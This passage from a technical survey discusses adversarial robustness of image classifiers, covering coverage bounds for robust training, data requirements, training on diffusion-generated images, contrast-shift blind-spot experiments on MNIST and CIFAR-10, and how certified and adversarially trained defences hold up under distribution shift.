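Khoury and Hadfield-Menell express the shortfall as a volume. A robust classifier has to be right throughout the tube of points within ε of the data manifold, but robust training constrains it directly only in the balls of radius ε around the samples. For a manifold M of dimension k in a d-dimensional space, with n samples, they prove that the balls cover at most this share of the tube:

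π^(k/2) · [Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · n · ε^k / vol(M)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and vol(M) is the manifold's k-dimensional volume, which is area when M is a surface. The radius ε must be small enough that the tube does not overlap itself.

The proof divides an upper bound on the total volume of the balls by a lower bound on the volume of the tube. The balls together have at most n times the volume of a single ball. The tube has at least vol(M) times the volume of a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε, because every point of the manifold has one such ball in its normal directions. If the number of samples stays fixed while the codimension grows, the ratio tends to zero.

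Their PLANES data give a concrete case. Each class is a flat square measuring 20 by 20, with 225 samples on a regular grid, and ε = 1. Every point of the square is within distance 1 of a sample. With k = 2, the ratio of gamma functions is 2/d, so the bound becomes

2π · 225 / (400d) ≈ 3.53/d

In 12 dimensions the balls cover at most 29% of the tube, and in 102 dimensions at most 3.5%.

Coverage is lost away from the plane. At height h from the plane, the ball around a sample has narrowed to a disc of radius √(1 − h²). In 102 dimensions nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer surface, and the average of h² is 100/102. At that height the discs have a radius of about 0.14, and all 225 together cover about 3.5% of the square. All the uncovered points are off-manifold, since the samples leave no gaps in the plane itself. Natural images have gaps along the manifold as well as off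 it, because their samples are also sparse along the manifold.

### Why nearest neighbours need fewer samples

A classifier can label inputs correctly outside the balls around the training points if it extends its labels sensibly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare a nearest-neighbour classifier with an idealised robust learner that guarantees the right label only within a distance ρ of each training point. They set ρ to the distance from the data manifold to the ideal boundary between the classes, which is 1 for PLANES.

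Suppose every point of the manifold is within δ of a sample. A point in the tube is then within ε + δ of some sample of its own class and at least 2ρ − ε away from every other class. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels it correctly if ε + δ ≤ 2ρ − ε, which simplifies to δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε). The idealised learner requires ε + δ ≤ ρ, that is, δ ≤ ρ − ε, so its samples have to be twice as close together.

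These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For parallel planes, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate the exact requirements from Pythagoras' theorem: δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε) for nearest neighbours and δ ≤ √(1 − ε²) for the idealised learner. The number of samples needed grows as 1/δ^k, so the idealised learner needs

(4 / (1 + ε))^(k/2)

times as many, which is always at least 2^(k/2). The ratio is exponential in the dimension of the manifold and does not depend on the codimension. It is between 2 and 4 for a two-dimensional plane, but at least 16,384 for a manifold of 28 dimensions.

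### Adversarial training on PLANES

To test the prediction, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks against PGD attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 1. They used 450, 1,682 and 6,498 samples across the two planes, which put every point of a plane within 1, 0.5 and 0.25 of a sample respectively. They tested the networks on the centres of the grid squares, the points farthest from any sample.

With 450 samples, attacks well inside the limit succeeded, and they needed smaller perturbations as the codimension rose. Denser grids made the networks more robust, mainly at low codimension. Nearest neighbours with 450 samples made no errors at any codimension and was more robust than adversarial training even with 6,498 samples.

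The perfect score is partly due to an alignment in the design that real data lack. When both planes carry the same grid, the nearest-neighbour boundary lies exactly halfway between them, however sparse the grid is.

Poor coverage cannot fully explain the networks' errors. With 6,498 samples, a learner that was right everywhere within distance 1 of each sample would withstand any perturbation up to √(1 − 0.25²) ≈ 0.97, whatever the codimension. The networks benefited from the extra samples mainly at low codimension, which suggests that after adversarial training they still made errors within distance 1 of the samples. Trying to certify that radius at each training point would have exposed this failure, but the certificates would not have covered inputs farther away.

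### What the coverage argument assumes

The idealised learner may behave arbitrarily outside the balls around its training points, but real networks do not. A Lipschitz bound, for example, holds everywhere in the input space, including off the manifold. Lipschitz networks correctly label and certify more than 60% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.14, although those images are far outside the training balls. Both the labels and the margins must therefore generalise to new images, and the coverage theorem cannot predict how well the margins will.

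The training data directly constrain only 3.5% of the tube, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the remainder the network gets wrong or how likely it is to fail. Natural inputs lie on the manifold, which has no volume within the tube, so they aren't random samples from the tube. An attacker needs only one bad point near a given input, and could find one even if the balls covered 99% of the tube.

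### How much data robust learning needs

A similar conclusion follows from a statistical argument that doesn't use balls. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. In Prach and Lampert's summary of the result, one training example is enough for an accurate classifier, but the number needed for robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε grows at least as fast as ε²√d / log d.

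Each coordinate in this model carries a weak clue about the class. One training example gives a poor estimate of each clue, but the errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up many coordinates. An attacker who changes every coordinate at once can make the errors add up, as in the linear example of the previous section. Unlike in that example, more data would reduce the errors here.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on image subsets of different sizes, choosing the best settings for each size. Robust classification needed significantly more images than ordinary classification to reach any given test accuracy.

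Prach and Lampert construct a harsher case, where the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the dimension. For a training set of 50,000 examples, their construction uses 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign matches the label. An ordinary classifier can use this sign to label every clean input correctly, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny perturbation. A robust classifier must instead get the label from the first 22 coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set includes at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for each rule.

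Most of those rules have no pattern at all, unlike the rules that separate cats from trucks. Prach and Lampert therefore looked for similar features in CIFAR-10, using principal components:

- The components after the first 512 hold only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network that saw nothing else reached 85% test accuracy, but a Lipschitz network could certify only 9% of its own training images.
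- The first 16 components hold 72% of the variance. A Lipschitz network certified 64% of the training images and 31% of the test images.
- With both sets together but the middle components missing, an ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy, while certified test accuracy was only 35%.

A perturbation destroys the faint features, which generalise well, and leaves the strongest ones, which generalise poorly. But CIFAR-10 only partly resembles the constructed case. Its first 512 components alone gave a certified test accuracy of 61%, almost the same as the full images, so the middle components hold features that are both robust and learnable.

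*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in image classifiers is not intrinsic to the task, though its results do not guarantee that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on the whole data distribution. Prach and Lampert also point out that people are both accurate and robust on these images. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in learning a robust classifier from the available examples.

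Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that in simple Gaussian and Bernoulli models, extra data can at first widen the gap between the test errors of adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers on unaltered inputs. They also identify when further data begins to close the gap. These results concern error on unaltered inputs, so they do not contradict the finding that robust accuracy improves with data.

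Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the expected robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability under perturbation. Only the accuracy part depends on the true labels, so training can use unlabelled images to improve stability. In theory, enough unlabelled data makes robust generalisation almost as easy as ordinary generalisation, and an algorithm based on this idea improved adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Certificates also describe stability, so unlabelled images could in principle enlarge certified radii, though they would not correct wrong labels.

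### Certified accuracy on training and test images

The gap is large on real images. At radius 36/255, a Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert trained on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 93% on the training images and 62% on the test images. An ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 100% on the training images to 94% on the test images.

The networks have enough capacity to fit the data robustly. After 3,000 passes through the training set without random cropping or flipping, one network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, about seven times the usual target. The restrictions on a Lipschitz network also do not prevent generalisation. Under one setting of a loss function, a single architecture reached 93.2% ordinary test accuracy but no certified accuracy, and under another setting it reached 76.8% ordinary and 61.7% certified accuracy.

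When Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data raised certified test accuracy by about 5 percentage points. They kept total computation constant, so longer training does not explain the gain, and increasing computation alone helped much less. If each further doubling added the same amount, closing the 31-point gap would take about six more, to 3.2 million images. On MNIST, however, the gains already shrink as accuracy nears its ceiling.

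They suggest that the gain comes from test images having closer neighbours in the training set. In support, their Lipschitz classifiers did better on average on test images with a nearby training image, at least when they measured closeness by the angle between images. This is only a correlation, and unusual images may be harder to classify for other reasons. Still, it indicates that protection far from the training data can be weaker than a single certified accuracy figure implies.

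### Training on generated images

The easiest source of additional images is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images resembling its training set. Adversarial training benefited first. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.58 points to 70.69%, for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

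Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, used the same images to train four certified designs. LOT and GloroNet are Lipschitz networks for the ℓ2 norm, and ℓ∞-dist Net and SortNet are their counterparts for the ℓ∞ norm. In each training pass, 70% of the images were generated and the rest were real. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, used three generated images for every real one to train CHORD LiResNet, a higher-capacity version of GloroNet. The table gives the best certified test accuracy for each design, at a radius of 8/255 for the ℓ∞ networks and 36/255 for the ℓ2 networks.

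| Network | Norm | CIFAR-10, real only | CIFAR-10, with generated | CIFAR-100, real only | CIFAR-100, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞ | 34.3% | 37.5% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| SortNet | ℓ∞ | 39.7% | 41.8% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| LOT | ℓ2 | 64.5% | 69.1% | 32.9% | 36.6% |
| GloroNet | ℓ2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| CHORD LiResNet | ℓ2 | 69.2% | 78.1% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

Altstidl and colleagues report their largest CIFAR-10 gain, 5.28 points, for a SortNet trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training to limit overfitting. But without generated images, SortNet works better with dropout, and the improvement over the previously published SortNet result is only 1.39 points. They also warn that changes as small as a different random seed can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. The gains for LOT and CHORD LiResNet are much larger than that.

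In the same study, a certified defence that propagates bounds through the network performed much worse with generated images, so these results apply mainly to Lipschitz networks.

Altstidl and colleagues found that certified training improved little beyond one million generated images, whatever the size of the network. At one million, the gap between training and test accuracy on unaltered images had mostly closed. By contrast, increasing the number of generated images from one million to 100 million has improved adversarial training by about 2.5 points. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that once certified training has enough data, further progress has to come from better algorithms and larger networks.

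The results for CHORD LiResNet support that conclusion. According to Prach and Lampert, it also used about one million generated images, yet it gained almost 9 points on CIFAR-10. The difference is more likely due to the network's greater capacity than to the filtering of its generated images. When Prach and Lampert added generated images without enlarging their own Lipschitz networks, the gains faded. The filter used a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images to discard the 20% of generated images whose intended labels looked least plausible. With real and generated images in equal numbers, filtering added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

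More capacity in turn requires more data. In 2026, Hu and colleagues found that enlarging LipNeXt raised its accuracy on unaltered images but lowered its certified accuracy, and they added generated images to correct this. Capacity seems to limit certified training at some points and data at others.

Adversarial training is also approaching practical limits. Brau and colleagues report that the best CIFAR-10 result now uses 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% robust accuracy. Based on a fitted scaling law, reaching the expected plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses images from a diffusion model and also trains the classifier's internal representations to match those of the diffusion model. The combination consistently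 improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it is an empirical defence without certificates.

It is less clear why generated images help. Hu and colleagues suggest it is because they are easier to classify. A Lipschitz network has limited capacity and uses much of it to memorise hard images near the boundary, so a larger share of easy images lets it learn a cleaner boundary. Generated images can hardly help by filling the space between training points. Even if a million of them were as varied as real photographs, the scaling that Prach and Lampert measured implies that the typical distance from a test image to its nearest neighbour would fall by only about 10%.

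The certified radii measured by Altstidl and colleagues suggest that generated images help in more than one way. For LOT, the generated images barely changed the distribution of radii, and the gain came from labelling more test images correctly. For SortNet, they did not improve accuracy on unaltered images, but the radii on test images grew, including on images the network misclassified.

If Hu and colleagues' explanation is right, generated images mostly reinforce what the training set already covers well. The diffusion model learns from the same 50,000 photographs, and a filter that removes doubtful images probably also removes some rare but valid ones. Because the test images come from the same collection as the training images, higher certified accuracy on them does not establish better protection for inputs the training set leaves uncovered, such as some recognisable images with unusually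 low contrast.

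## What did the blind-spot experiments find?

Zhang and colleagues tested adversarially trained and certified networks on low-contrast images of this kind. They first checked whether attacks succeed more often on ordinary test images that lie far from the training data. They then changed the contrast and brightness of test images, often so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and attacked the altered images.

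### Distance from the training images

Pixel distance is a poor guide to how unusual an image is. If a digit moves two pixels to the left, many pixel values change, but it is still an ordinary digit. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared embeddings, taken from one of a network's later layers. Let h(x) be the embedding of a test image x, and let x₁ to x₅ be the training images with the closest embeddings. The distance from x to the training set is then

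D(x) = (1/5) · Σᵢ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

The experiments tested adversarially trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label, and applied it only to images the network had labelled correctly. An attack succeeded if the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation was below the training limit ε, which was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

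On all three datasets, the success rate tended to rise with distance. The trend was the same whether the embeddings came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, it also held when distance was averaged over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours instead of five. The pattern was the same on German traffic signs, and results were very similar for a small certified CIFAR-10 network.

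These results fit the idea that robust training mainly protects the surroundings of the training images, but the more distant images may also be harder to classify. A digit drawn halfway between a four and a nine is probably far from most training images and also close to the boundary between the two classes. Its closeness to the boundary would be enough to make it easy to attack. Separating the two explanations would require comparing images that are equally hard to classify but lie at different distances from the training images. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites several works that found adversarial examples in sparse regions of the training data. It explains that networks cannot learn an accurate boundary from so few examples, which combines distance and difficulty.

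Zhang and colleagues also compared whole datasets. They reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions and estimated how densely the training and test images filled that space. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler (K-L) divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. The table gives the divergence for embeddings from the adversarially trained network and the average distance D, rescaled so that the datasets are comparable.

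| Dataset | Attack limit (ℓ∞) | K-L divergence | Average distance | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.423 | 6.4% | 86.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.399 | 9.7% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 ≈ 0.03 | 0.571 | 0.672 | 37.9% | 87.0% |

Attack success rises with the divergence, but this is weak evidence. There are only three datasets, and by average distance, MNIST's test set is closer to its training set than Fashion-MNIST's is. The attack limits also differ. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Fashion-MNIST is easier to defend than MNIST, but they set its attack limit to a third of MNIST's because training with a larger limit would have reduced accuracy too much.

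The CIFAR-10 figure is probably too low as well. If 37.9% of attacks succeed, the model still classifies about 54% of all test images correctly under attack. But Zhang and colleagues note that 20 steps of PGD bring accuracy on this dataset below 50%.

### The contrast shift

The second experiment replaces each pixel value x with

x′ = αx + β

where α is 1 or slightly less and β is zero or slightly more. Here pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5. On the scale from 0 to 1 used so far, the same change is x′ = αx + (1 − α)/2 + β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 this becomes 0.9x + 0.10, so a black background turns a very dark grey and white strokes stay white.

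The attacker then looks for a small perturbation of the shifted image. Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on adversarially trained networks and on two methods with formal guarantees, one by Wong and Kolter and one by Sinha and colleagues (2018). The second method's guarantee concerns the average loss over nearby data distributions. The table compares the original images with those shifted by α = 0.9 and β = 0.05.

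| Defence | Dataset | Attack limit ε | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shifted | Success, original | Success, shifted | Success, shifted, at 0.9ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 98.2% | 98.5% | 9.70% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| Adversarial training | Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 6.40% | 62.60% | 55.95% |
| Wong and Kolter | MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 97.5% | 97.4% | 2.15% | 86.35% | 80.70% |
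| Wong and Kolter | Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 6.85% | 69.95% | 65.20% |
| Sinha and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ2, 2 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 12.20% | 58.90% | 45.60% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2, 2 | 88.5% | 87.8% | 31.40% | 69.10% | 62.85% |

The last column uses a stricter limit because multiplying every pixel by 0.9 also scales the distances between images by 0.9, which gives an attacker with an unchanged limit relatively more room. The stricter limit makes only a modest difference for the shift in the table, but a much larger one when β is zero. For the adversarially trained MNIST network with α = 0.9 and β = 0, the success rate was 75.20% at the original limit and 15.20% at the stricter one.

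The defences in this table are hard to compare because most of the rows use different threat models. Adversarial training and Wong and Kolter's certified method faced the same one only on Fashion-MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. Neither prevented the problem there, as the attack succeeded on 62.60% of images against adversarial training and 69.95% against the certified network. The certified network was also 7 points less accurate to begin with, so the gap in attack success is weak evidence about which kind of training copes better with the shift.

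### Why accuracy survives when robustness does not

The shift 0.9x + 0.10 raises a pixel's value by 0.10 · (1 − x), which is at most 0.10. For the ℓ∞ networks, this keeps the shifted image inside the ball of radius ε around the original. A network that labels every point in that ball correctly must also label the shifted image correctly, so robust training alone can explain why accuracy stayed high.

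With Wong and Kolter's method, the shifted image can lie on the edge of the ball, because the shift and the training limit are both 0.10, but every certificate for an original image still covers its shifted copy. Their published MNIST network has certificates for 94% of the test images at this limit, so its accuracy on the shifted images must be at least 94%. The experiment used a slightly different network, with an accuracy of 97.5% instead of 98.2%.

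The shifted copy of an image has much less certified protection than the original. By the triangle inequality, a certified radius of r at the original guarantees only r − 0.10 at a copy shifted by 0.10. Wong and Kolter found that training pushed the certified radii of correctly classified images to about 0.1, the limit they trained for, which leaves almost no guarantee at the copy. Zhang and colleagues chose their range of α to suit ε, and their strongest shift on MNIST, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, raises a black background by 0.30, the full ε. The adversarially trained network still labelled 98.1% of those shifted images correctly, but the attack succeeded on 99.95% of them.

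By the same reasoning, the network kept much of its robustness under the weaker shift in the table. About 90% of the original MNIST images withstood attacks up to 0.3. If they really are robust to that limit, their shifted copies must withstand any perturbation up to 0.2. Under the stricter test, attacks up to 0.27 succeeded on 82.50% of the shifted images. So for roughly 70% of the images or more, the smallest successful perturbation fell from above 0.3 to between 0.20 and 0.27. This looks like a collapse when measured by the success rate at a fixed limit, because the smallest successful perturbation falls just below the limit for so many images at once.

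A simple sum accounts for most of the variation between shifts. Adding the rise in the background to the attacker's limit gives the brightest value to which an attacker can raise a black pixel. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, the success rates line up with this value as follows:

- 9.7% at 0.30
- 15% at 0.32
- 52% at 0.34
- 75% at 0.35
- 82% at 0.36
- 94% to 95% at 0.40

The certified MNIST network shows the same pattern at its own scale, rising from 2% at 0.10 to about 29% at 0.15 and 86% at 0.20.

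The weights of the adversarially trained network suggest a mechanism. Its first layer uses only three of its 32 filters, and each of these rescales the pixels and sets everything below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is just above 0.3, an attacker who can add at most 0.3 to a black pixel cannot raise it above the threshold. The same perturbation raises a background pixel of 0.10 to 0.40, which is above the threshold. No training image had a grey background, so training did not require a higher threshold.

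It also follows that every successful attack within 0.3 of a shifted image is an attack within 0.40 of the original. A simpler explanation than sparse regions of the data is therefore that the networks are robust to about the distance their training required, measured from images like those in the training set, and the shift covers part of that distance before the attack begins.

This explanation fits the network by Sinha and colleagues less well, because its attack limit is an ℓ2 length of 2. If four-fifths of an MNIST image is black background, the shift alone has a length of at least 0.10 × √627 ≈ 2.5. The shifted image then lies outside the ℓ2 ball around the original, so robustness within that ball cannot explain why accuracy stayed at 98.4%. The network must have generalised to the new contrast in some other way. However, in *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, neither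 adversarial nor certified training helped networks generalise to the brightened digits in a set of corrupted MNIST images.

### What the attack implies for certificates

The attack did not break any proof. If an attack within 0.1 succeeds on a shifted image, that image cannot have had a certificate at radius 0.1. The attacked image cannot have one either, because the shifted image lies within 0.1 of it and has a different label.

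The attack results set an upper limit on certified accuracy. The network trained with Wong and Kolter's method labelled 97.4% of the shifted MNIST images correctly, and the attack succeeded on 86.35% of those. At most 97.4% × 13.65% ≈ 13% of the shifted images can therefore be both correctly labelled and certified at 0.1, compared with 94% of the original images for their published network. On Fashion-MNIST the limit is 24%, compared with 65%. The true figures may be lower, because the attack can miss adversarial examples and the certification method can fail to certify images that are robust.

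Wong and Kolter suggest using certificates to detect possible attacks by flagging every input that has no certificate. This catches every perturbation within the limit that turns a right answer into a wrong one, but it also flags some harmless inputs. It would flag at least 86% of the correctly labelled shifted MNIST images even if nobody had attacked them, so the guarantee would still hold but the system would be of little use.

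An adversarially trained network does not indicate when an input falls in a blind spot, and Zhang and colleagues found that embedding distance does not reliably identify such inputs either. They compared the distances of the original MNIST test images with those of copies shifted by α = 0.7 and β = 0. The attack succeeded on 98.60% of the shifted copies, but the two distributions of distances were too similar to reliably distinguish the copies from the originals.

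### Are the shifted images in a blind spot?

That last result fits poorly with the study's own explanation, which is that blind spots lie far from the training data. The first experiment measured that distance using embeddings, but in the second, nearly every image became vulnerable while its embedding distance hardly changed. This is likely because the embeddings come from networks whose labels barely depend on contrast, and so may discard most of the information about it. The images did move in pixel space, since almost the whole background changed at once. The contrast experiment is good evidence that robustness can disappear without a loss of accuracy, but it does not confirm that embedding distance predicts where this will happen.

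Zhang and colleagues also write that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots, because an attacker can easily find small perturbations that fool the model. This assumes that images that are easy to attack are far from the training data, but they might just be hard to classify. Their conclusion that adversarial training cannot scale to such datasets now looks too strong, given the later gains from training on generated images, although those gains have taken a lot of computation.

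Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack is outside the threat model of the defences. The shift and the perturbation together can change a pixel by 0.40 from the original image, while the developers trained the network to withstand changes of up to 0.3. If one attacker makes both changes, the attack exceeds the limit the defence was designed for. This objection is weaker when the low contrast is not the attacker's doing, as when a scanner records white ink on black paper with a greyish background. The attacker then changes the image the system would have received anyway by no more than 0.3.

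Much therefore depends on whether the shifted images are valid inputs. Zhang and colleagues call them valid because people recognise them easily, but people also recognise most adversarial examples, so recognisability doesn't show that an image lies on the data manifold. The better argument for their validity is that uneven lighting and faded ink often produce slightly grey digits, which are missing from MNIST because of how its makers prepared the images.

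### Training on shifted images

If the networks failed because they had never trained on grey backgrounds, adding such images to the training set should help. Zhang and colleagues accept that this may remove some blind spots, but argue that nobody can list every variation of a complicated image in advance.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, reduced the contrast of MNIST in the same way, with α between 0.93 and 0.97 and β = 0, but changed the training images as well as the test images. After adversarial training, robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 was between 94.6% and 95.5%, compared with 95.1% on the original images. They also tried stronger reductions, with α around 0.8, on a version of MNIST that contained only pure black and pure white, and robust accuracy stayed above 98%.

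Low-contrast digits are therefore not much harder to defend in themselves, and most of the damage in the blind-spot experiment probably came from the mismatch between training and test images. The comparison is inexact, though, because Ding and colleagues did not add the extra brightness β, which caused much of that damage, and each of their networks had to handle only one level of contrast.

Retraining may not be enough for photographs. Ding and colleagues moved the pixel values of CIFAR-10 towards mid-grey and retrained on the altered images. An ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 93.8%, but robust accuracy after adversarial training fell from 43.2% to 33.0%. The training and test images matched, so a lack of low-contrast training images cannot explain the loss. Lower contrast brings the classes closer together while the limit on the attacker's changes stays the same, but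 Ding and colleagues found that the distance between classes does not fully explain such differences.

A defence can also target this weakness directly. *Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that its networks had a less steep loss on brightened and darkened images than networks trained with two standard forms of adversarial training. A less steep loss should make small perturbations less harmful, but this measurement does not give an attack success rate to compare with those above.

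### From digits to photographs

MNIST is unusually easy to defend because almost all of its pixels are close to black or white, so a network can ignore small changes by applying a threshold. Ding and colleagues trained a certified network with Wong and Kolter's method for an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The proven upper bound on its error was 37.7% on ordinary MNIST, but only 3.0% when they rounded every pixel to black or white. A defence that relies so heavily on a black background will do badly when the background turns grey. Thresholding doesn't work this way on photographs, so the jump from 10% to 94% may overstate what a similar shift would do on other datasets.

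The best evidence on photographs comes from *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which evaluated 706 robust networks, most of them adversarially trained, on distribution-shifted images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points across all the shifts and by 32 points under contrast changes.

Accuracy on unattacked images fell too, so part of this loss has nothing to do with blind spots. After the shifts, the network with the highest robust accuracy on the original images fell from 93.3% to 76.0% in ordinary accuracy and from 70.8% to 44.5% in robust accuracy. Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy shows that attacks succeeded on about 24% of correctly labelled images before the shifts and about 41% after them. Robustness on correctly labelled images therefore declined, as it did on MNIST, but the decline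 was much smaller.

Li and colleagues found that extra training images, real or generated, raised robustness on shifted data by more than expected from the improvement on the original data. Stronger augmentation also raised it, but for most methods the gain was smaller than expected. Across the networks, robust accuracy on shifted images rose almost linearly with robust accuracy on the original ones. If that trend continues, a network with perfect robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set would reach only 66% on the shifted images.

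## How do certified and empirical defences compare under distribution shift?

Later studies have tested both kinds of defence on many shifts besides the contrast change, and several report much smaller losses. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies do not all measure the same thing.

### Three measurements

A network's accuracy on shifted images with known labels can be measured in three ways, given a limit ε on how much an attack may change each image. Plain accuracy is the share of images the network labels correctly without an attack. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after a particular attack has searched for a change that causes an error. Certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly with a proof that no change within the limit would alter the label. Plain accuracy is always the highest of the three and certified accuracy the lowest.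 The network's true robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under every change within the limit, lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

Accuracy under attack depends on the strength of the attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores every empirical defence with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. Earlier tests with AutoAttack had shown that almost all the papers examined overestimated the robustness of their defences.

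Plain accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be very far apart. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, an adversarially trained network in *CTBENCH* labelled 93.8% of test images correctly under attack, but a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten. Plain accuracy on shifted images is an even weaker guide to robustness. In *OODRobustBench*, CARD-Deck, a method designed for corrupted images, labelled 83.5% of shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.5% under attack. An ordinary adversarially trained network scored 64.6% and 30.2%.

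Studies of randomized smoothing often report the average certified radius instead of certified accuracy at one radius. This average usually includes all test images and counts mislabelled ones as having a radius of zero. It can therefore fall because the network mislabels more images, because the radii on correctly labelled images shrink, or for both reasons.

### Plain accuracy on corrupted images

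*CTBENCH* compares six certified training methods and two forms of adversarial training on MNIST-C, a version of the MNIST test set with 15 kinds of corruption that none of the networks saw in training. The comparison covers only plain accuracy, and the score is accuracy on the corrupted images divided by accuracy on the originals.

Certified training improved this score over ordinary training on most corruptions. Both certified and adversarial training failed on the brightened digits, but certified training did better when the corruption reduced a digit to its edges, and adversarial training did better on stripes. Models with higher certified accuracy on the original digits did not reliably score better. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, both kinds of robust training did better than ordinary training on blur, noise and pixelation, but worse on changes in brightness and contrast. *CTBENCH* attributes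 this to robust training mainly protecting the immediate surroundings of each image, whereas a global change moves the image outside them.

The ratio of accuracy after a distribution shift to accuracy before it can make a weak classifier look better than it is. For example, a certified network with 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 might keep 95% of that accuracy after a shift, while an ordinary network with 91% accuracy keeps only 70%. The certified network has the higher ratio, but it labels 51% of the shifted images correctly, compared with 64% for the ordinary network.

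The benefit also depends on the kind of shift. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several collections of images, called domains, and tested them on a domain left out of training. On all four of their standard benchmarks, adversarially trained networks had lower plain accuracy on the unseen domain than ordinary networks and kept a smaller share of their original accuracy. Robust training may help with noise and blur without helping a network trained on paintings and cartoons to recognise sketches.

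### Accuracy under attack

*OODRobustBench* is the largest test of this kind. Its shifts for CIFAR-10 include four collections of new images and 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Losses varied widely around the average of 18 percentage points given in the previous section. The average loss was 9 points under Gaussian noise, 30 under fog, and 38 on a collection of drawings and other renditions. On ImageNet the average loss across all shifts was 27 points.

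Li and colleagues conclude that more robust networks lose more robust accuracy under a shift, which is true in percentage points but not always in proportion. Of the CIFAR-10 networks in their main table, the most robust lost 37% of its robust accuracy, while the least robust lost 42%, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%.

A network's robust accuracy on the original images predicts its robust accuracy on shifted images very well for most shifts, but poorly for noise, fog and contrast. One adversarially trained network lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, five times the average loss, and its score on the original test set did not predict this.

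Alhamoud and colleagues also attacked their networks on the unseen domains, using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. The table shows the results for adversarial training. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correctly labelled images on which the attack succeeded. Each cell gives the figure for the training domains first and the unseen domain second.

| Benchmark | Plain accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success on correctly labelled images |
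|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 18% → 25% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 27% → 35% |
| VLCS (photos from four sources) | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 26% → 32% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 26% → 86% |
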